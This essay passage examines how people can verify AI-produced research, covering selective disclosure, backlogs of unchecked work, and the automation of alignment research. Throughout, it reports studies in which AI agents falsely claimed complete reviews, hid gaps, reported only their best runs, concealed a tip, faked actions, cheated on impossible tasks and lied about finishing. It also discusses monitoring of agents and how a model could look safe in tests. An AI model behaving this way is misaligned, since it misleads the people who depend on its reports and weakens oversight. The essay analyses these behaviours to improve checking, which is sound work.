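Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Part of that difference may come from the mix of tasks, since some were harder than others. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

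Telling agents to share the work among several copies of themselves led them to open more files but didn't make their reports more honest. With each of the six models in that experiment, agents hid or denied the gap in at least 83% of the reviews that were still incomplete.

The researchers used only five tasks and designed them to bring out this behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work. But the recordings show that the agents didn't open files they claimed to have read, which is clear without guessing what the models intended. Anyone who wants to know what an AI searched should look at such a recording instead of asking the AI.

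### When the searcher wants a particular result

A searcher with aims of its own may also mislead people by choosing which true findings to report. Checking those findings doesn't reveal what it left out.

Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that a sceptical reader can sometimes force such a searcher to disclose everything. Suppose a company seeking approval for a drug has run ten trials. The company can withhold trials but can't invent results, because the regulator checks whatever is submitted. If the company submits seven successes, the regulator, who knows there were ten trials, assumes that the other three failed.

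If one of those three had succeeded, the company would gain by submitting it too, so it would withhold only failures. The regulator has already counted the withheld ones as failures, so withholding them gains the company nothing, and the regulator learns the true score.

Readers can push a searcher to disclose everything it found by assuming the worst about whatever it leaves out. This works only if the searcher can withhold facts but not falsify them, which an independent check helps to ensure. The reader must also know which result the searcher wants, and disclosure must take little effort or money. Finally, the reader has to be sceptical enough, and people often are not. In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people who received no information tended to guess that the hidden news was better than it was.

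The reader must know what the searcher knows, and this is the condition that AI searches most often fail to meet. If the regulator doesn't know how many trials there were, seven successes could be out of ten or out of 200.

The problem is worse when the searcher reports nothing. Suppose an AI that favours the drug searches medical records for a deadly side effect. Before the search, the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the side effect exists, and a 60% chance that the search would find proof if it does. If an honest AI reports nothing, the probability that the side effect exists falls to 29%. But if the AI would have hidden any proof, the probability stays at 50%, because the AI would report nothing either way.

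Assuming the worst, as in Milgrom's example, won't work for the regulator, because an honest search for a side effect that doesn't exist also leaves nothing to report. A regulator who assumed a hidden danger whenever no side effect was reported would reject every safe drug.

### Experiments with AI systems that withhold

Some AI agents have reported only their best results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to improve methods for training AI. The agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their working notes showed that they knew they were selecting results this way. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch AI removed the effect of selection beyond what the rules allowed.

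Luck alone can make the best of many runs look like an improvement. If 20 runs of the same method differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best will on average score about 1.9 points above the method's true score. Confirming that the best run took place won't reveal this, but repeating it probably will, because the new score will usually be lower.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a related weakness in papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers they examined were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. A check that only tested whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87 to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

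Other experiments tested whether models conceal things when they have a reason to. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), models played a trader who had used a secret tip about a merger and then had to say whether they had received one. When the trader's manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in a Gemma model and 13 points higher in a Qwen model than when the manager knew. The size of the effect depended on the wording, but its direction fits Milgrom's condition, since concealment can work only on a reader who doesn't know there is something to disclose.

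Checking reported findings one by one can catch a lie, but not a finding the AI leaves out. In *Four Bridges* (2026), several models played a game in which an informed player knew which room was deadly. As the informed player, GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. The two Claude models mostly proposed the deadly room to another player. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld what it knew, by keeping quiet or by agreeing to a plan that put someone in that room. The game shows that models can differ in how they deceive, but not how often these models would hide a finding from an employer.

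Milgrom's argument applies again if the reader can find out what the searcher saw. Whoever uses the AI can fix the number of experiments in advance, or keep a log of every run and every file opened. Software outside the AI's control has to write the log, because AI agents sometimes fake actions. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

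### Who chose the question?

Before any search begins, an AI can also influence what people learn by suggesting what to look for. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Those working on a specific question usually brought it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. All three authors have ties to OpenAI. The scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they probably use AI more than most scientists.

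If an AI proposes ten experiments on well-studied proteins and none on neglected ones, a laboratory can carry out all ten perfectly without learning that an experiment on a neglected protein would have been better. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans reported in *Nature* in 2026 that AI tools increase the impact of individual scientists but narrow the range of topics that science as a whole studies.

Trattner, a media researcher at the University of Bergen, proposes a partial remedy in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (2026). Journals already ask authors whether they used AI, but he objects that the answer doesn't show which of their choices AI influenced. He wants researchers to keep a short record of those choices as they work, so that other people can check them.

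Existing papers rarely record which methods a language model suggested or which suggestions the researchers rejected. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never included these details. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (2026), on AI in health economics, gives a reason: disclosure rules were designed to establish who wrote a document, not who selected the evidence.

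Asking researchers to disclose every prompt would probably be a mistake. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* notes that even modest AI use can produce hundreds of prompts, and that some otherwise honest researchers would rather disclose nothing than spend hours sorting them. This is a reason to keep a short record during the work instead. *TRACE* (2026) describes a working prototype that stores what a researcher asked an AI agent to do, what the agent chose, what someone checked, and who accepted the result, though its developers don't claim that it leads to better research.

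A decision record can show that a researcher took up one of the AI's five proposals and dropped the other four, but not what the AI failed to propose. A research group could look for missing proposals by having its members write down their own questions before they consult the AI, then comparing the lists. The overlap formula wouldn't give a meaningful total, because there is no fixed number of good questions. But if a topic keeps appearing on the members' lists and never on the AI's, the group has found a gap that testing the AI's proposals would not have revealed.

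## What can be done when nothing outside the AI can confirm a finding, or not in time?

Even if an AI proposes all the right experiments, a laboratory may have time to run only a tenth of them, because checking is slower than searching. For other claims, such as a forecast for 2060, no check will be possible until long after people have to act.

### Checks that can't keep up

In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* adds that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments.

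The survey recruited scientists from online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users. A longer backlog also does little harm if the extra hypotheses are bad. The survey didn't measure the hypotheses' quality, but Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many seem worth considering.

Checking also takes some of the time that AI saves, which averages nearly seven hours a week. Among scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, though they may have checked other answers outside the chat.

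Speeding up the search has a limited effect when checking is slow. If a team spends half its time on each, an instant search would only double its output. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic reached this limit when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it.

Automation can speed up some checks too, and in computational fields scientists can often test an idea entirely on a computer. But James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that robots can still do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

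Theoretical computer scientists can check some proofs by machine, but people still have to decide which papers deserve attention. STOC, a leading conference in the field, had about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. They limited each author to five papers but still received 1,665 submissions.

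Submissions to STOC are now public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Each paper must come with a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining it, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

A good talk doesn't show that a theorem is true, and the rule could exclude a correct proof that its authors can't explain. The organisers accept this because a conference is also a place for people to learn from each other. The video also makes submitting a paper more work, which may discourage people who have put little effort into the paper.

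Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the time and expertise needed to write a plausible paper used to protect science by limiting the number of bad papers to filter out. AI has reduced the work of writing papers much more than the work of checking them, an imbalance that curl's maintainers also faced.

Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem. Paper mills, which produce papers for profit, can keep using unreliable models, and each paper still needs its own check. This argument depends on AI checkers remaining weak or expensive, since a cheap and reliable one could examine every submission. Ma cites tests in which AI systems missed many of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts.

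### Choosing what to check

Suppose an AI gives a laboratory 1,000 hypotheses and rates 100 of them promising. Of the promising hypotheses, 40 are true, compared with 45 of the other 900. The laboratory can run 100 tests. If it tests the promising hypotheses, it gets 40 findings, while testing 100 chosen at random would produce about 8 or 9.

The laboratory would get the same 40 findings even if 180 of the other 900 hypotheses were true, because testing only the hypotheses the AI chose doesn't reveal which true ones it missed.

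The laboratory could instead test 80 promising hypotheses and 20 chosen at random from the rest. It would expect 33 findings instead of 40, but it would probably notice if the AI was overlooking many good ideas. The chance that at least three of the 20 succeeded would be 79% if 180 of the other hypotheses were true, and 8% if only 45 were.

The AI shouldn't choose the random sample. The laboratory has to finish every test in the sample, even those that look unpromising, or the AI's ratings will still influence it.

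Anthropic faces a similar choice in monitoring its own AI agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that automated monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. This makes sense if the ranking is good, but reviewing only the top 50 can't show whether it is.

To find out what they were missing, people could also read ten of the other records at random every week, as lawyers sample discarded documents. If they found nothing serious in a year, they could still be missing something serious in up to about 0.6% of the rest, or nearly 600 records a week, provided the rate stayed constant.

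Codreanu suggests that AI could score hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. The weight given to each would matter, because about half of the scientists surveyed already said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, and a score that favours feasibility would push them further that way. It also makes sense to prioritise tests whose results would change a decision. If a company will drop a drug whatever the next assay shows, the laboratory can use its time better elsewhere.

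### Claims that have no check

Some claims would remain unconfirmed even if laboratories had unlimited time and staff. A forecast that a town's sea wall will fail by 2060, for example, can't be confirmed before the town has to decide about repairs. Other claims explain events that can't be repeated. Documents can show what a bank's managers did before it collapsed, but nobody can rerun the year to see whether the bank would have survived under other managers.

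Other conclusions, such as whether a law is fair or which of two research programmes is more promising, rest on judgement. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith calls such work conceptual research and gives philosophy and futurism as examples. People think and argue about these questions, but they never get to see the answer. Experts can judge them without the AI, but their persistent disagreements suggest their judgement is a weak check.

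Some tests are too dangerous to run. Nobody should release a modified virus to find out whether it spreads, or put an untested AI in charge of a power grid to see whether it causes a blackout.

An AI may also produce a result that no expert can follow. If the result is a formal proof, a proof checker can still confirm it. But no such program exists for an argument in ordinary language about whether a new technology is safe.

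Some of these claims become testable later. Carlsmith points out that researchers could once only theorise about AI systems that deceive their developers, and that more capable models have since let them test some of those theories.

### Safety research done by AI

Alignment research, which is research on making AI systems behave as people intend, involves most of these difficulties. Many people hope AI will take over this work, because there are few human researchers and they work slowly compared with the pace of AI development.

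Carlsmith divides the work by how people can evaluate it. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on programming tasks. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run experiments, interpret the results and test those interpretations with more experiments. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about having AI do this empirical work because people have a good record of evaluating science. He worries more about conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to prepare for.

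His plan is to automate the empirical research first and use it to make the conceptual research easier to evaluate. For example, AI researchers could run large numbers of experiments on which methods help people find mistakes in an argument.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful about plans of this kind. They argue that someone must eventually combine all the research into one estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). That estimate can be badly wrong even if every experiment behind it is sound.

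Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Developers train AI systems to produce work that reviewers approve of, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, it might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

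Carlsmith agrees that combining the evidence is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances, and that it can then help with the rest. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the empirical work already involves many small judgements about what to measure and what a result means. They offer arguments rather than experiments, so how often these judgements go wrong is still unknown.

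Commercial pressure may help. Carlsmith notes that companies also need to evaluate AI's work in biology, physics and business, and that the methods they develop could carry over to safety research. But a reply to *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong points out that safety research differs from research that makes AI more capable, which developers can ultimately judge by objective measures such as revenue and can try again if it fails. Safety research depends on fallible human judgement, and a serious failure may leave no second chance.

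*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is the best recent experiment, but it covers only the part of the problem that is easiest to measure. It tested automated researchers on ten known faults in AI models and measured improvement with public benchmarks and automated auditing tools. The comparison group was 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the fault in question.

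The result supports Carlsmith's optimism about work with a clear measure of success. It provides little evidence about the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, as the researchers acknowledge in their limitations section. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks. They checked for side effects only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a fix could have damaged other abilities unnoticed.

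It is also hard for outsiders to know how much AI research AI already does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's own AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That share includes work on making models more capable as well as safety research.

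According to IT之家, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude studied how much AI was involved in them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. AI "led" a task if it completed most of it from a general instruction while people only supervised.

The 26% share of work rated as "leading" is sensitive to small errors in Claude's ratings. More than 90% of the work was rated as at least a collaboration between people and AI, so much of it fell just below "leading". If Claude had wrongly rated a tenth of the collaborative work as "leading", the true share would be about 19%. People could test for this by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, and in October it announced that six people from METR had received employee-like access.

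### Observable consequences

When people can't test a claim directly, they can sometimes test something that would follow from it. Suppose an AI predicts that a supplier will go bankrupt within a year. The finance department can find out whether the supplier has started paying its bills late. If 80% of companies heading for bankruptcy start paying late and 20% of other companies do, finding late payments raises a 10% chance of bankruptcy to 31%.

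This method assumes that the consequence is much less likely if the claim is false. If half of all healthy companies also paid late, the probability would rise only to 15%. In safety research, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if a dangerous model would behave well too, for example because it recognised the test.

The experiment with ten known faults is evidence that AI can improve observable behaviour. But its benchmarks are only stand-ins for how a model will behave in real use, and none of the ten improvements shows that the model is safe in general.

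### A good record on easier cases

Another substitute is to use an AI's record on questions people could check as a reason to trust it on questions nobody can check. This assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones, as a company does when it stops phoning to check invoices. But questions often go unchecked because they are harder.

AI systems perform well on some tasks that have no answer key, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues don't think this shows that skill carries over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. People can usually tell good writing from bad, so developers could train the models on people's reactions to it. This isn't possible for questions that people themselves often get wrong.

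There is also evidence that models behave differently when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Someone who had only seen these models work on tasks they could solve might not have expected this. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that the gap between models' performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones has widened as developers train them more on checkable tasks.

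Researchers can test the assumption with questions that seem uncheckable but aren't. They could train an AI using feedback from people who know little about a subject, then have experts grade its answers. If the AI learned to impress the amateurs without being right, the experts would notice. They could also give the AI a finished research project that is too recent to be in its training data, and compare the AI's conclusions with the project's findings. Both tests are most informative when the questions are about as hard as those the AI will face later.

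### Splitting a claim into parts

A long argument is easier to check in pieces. Mathematicians already use a tool called leanblueprint to divide large proofs into short statements that different people can work on. Ma proposes something similar for other sciences. Researchers would publish a map of a paper's claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper, showing which support which. A reviewer could then examine one link without reconstructing the whole argument. Ma has built a working prototype, but it is only a proof of concept, and making the map takes researchers extra time.

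For this to work, the parts have to be easier to judge than the whole, and people have to know how to put them back together. Bowkis and colleagues doubt both. Splitting up a safety assessment may leave questions that experts still disagree about, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one.

Recombining the parts is risky because they may share an assumption. Suppose a new AI system has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems work, and there is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are therefore not evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 10%, a hundred times higher, even though each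 paper may have reported its result correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such a map helps only with assumptions that someone has noticed.

### AI critics and debate

An AI can be a useful critic even when it couldn't have written a better answer itself. Motwani and colleagues had two small language models write several stories and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to ones written in a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was greater for the larger model.

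Motwani and colleagues then trained a model on its own comparisons, adding new criteria as training went on. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also improved scores on a test of health questions by 14.6%.

A critic with fixed criteria worked less well. When a judge scored every story against the same list, the scores rose steadily, but the outside judge found no consistent improvement in the stories. The model had learned to satisfy the list, as a search can exploit an assay. The success with changing criteria is also more convincing for fiction than for factual claims, because readers can judge whether they enjoyed a story, but their approval doesn't show that a safety argument is correct.

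In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The judge may not need to understand everything, because each AI has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's argument. This assumes that a false step is easier to expose than to defend, and that the judge will recognise it when it is pointed out. If the debaters are versions of the same model, both may miss the same mistake.

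Debate suits an argument that fails if one step fails, such as a proof. Bowkis and colleagues object that safety assessments combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, perhaps none of them decisive. Carlsmith also doubts how far critics can help a judge who lacks the relevant knowledge. He imagines a large team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory, and thinks they would do badly even with AIs debating the issues for them.

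### Acting in ways that can be undone

People can also act on an unconfirmed claim in ways that limit the damage if it turns out to be false. A company that suspects a supplier will go bankrupt can place smaller orders and find a second supplier. If the prediction is wrong, the company has lost a little money and can go back to ordering as before. If it had cancelled the contract, it might not get the same terms again.

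Nobody could know beforehand whether videos would improve STOC, so the organisers describe the conference's rules as experiments and plan to change them according to what works.

Software can also stop an action before it does any harm. Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions its AI agents made in August 2026. Its monitoring blocked about 0.002% of the actions, or roughly 20,000, before the agents could carry them out. This shows that checking every action beforehand is possible on a very large scale, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions the system let through.

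Acting reversibly helps only if people discover a mistake while they can still correct it. If a safety assessment is wrong, the AI system could do permanent damage before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues therefore don't expect trial and error to correct safety research the way it has corrected physics.

Small steps can also add up to a change that is hard to reverse. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to AI may seem to go well at first and make people complacent. A laboratory could in principle take the work back at any time, but after some years it might no longer have enough people who know how to do it.

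Sometimes every option is partly irreversible. If the town with the old sea wall repairs it unnecessarily, it can't get the money back, and if it waits too long, it may lose houses. Suppose the repair costs £10 million and would prevent a flood costing £200 million. The repair is worth the money if the chance of that flood is above 5%. An AI forecast of 30% could be three times too high without changing the decision, but a forecast of 6% would need much better support.
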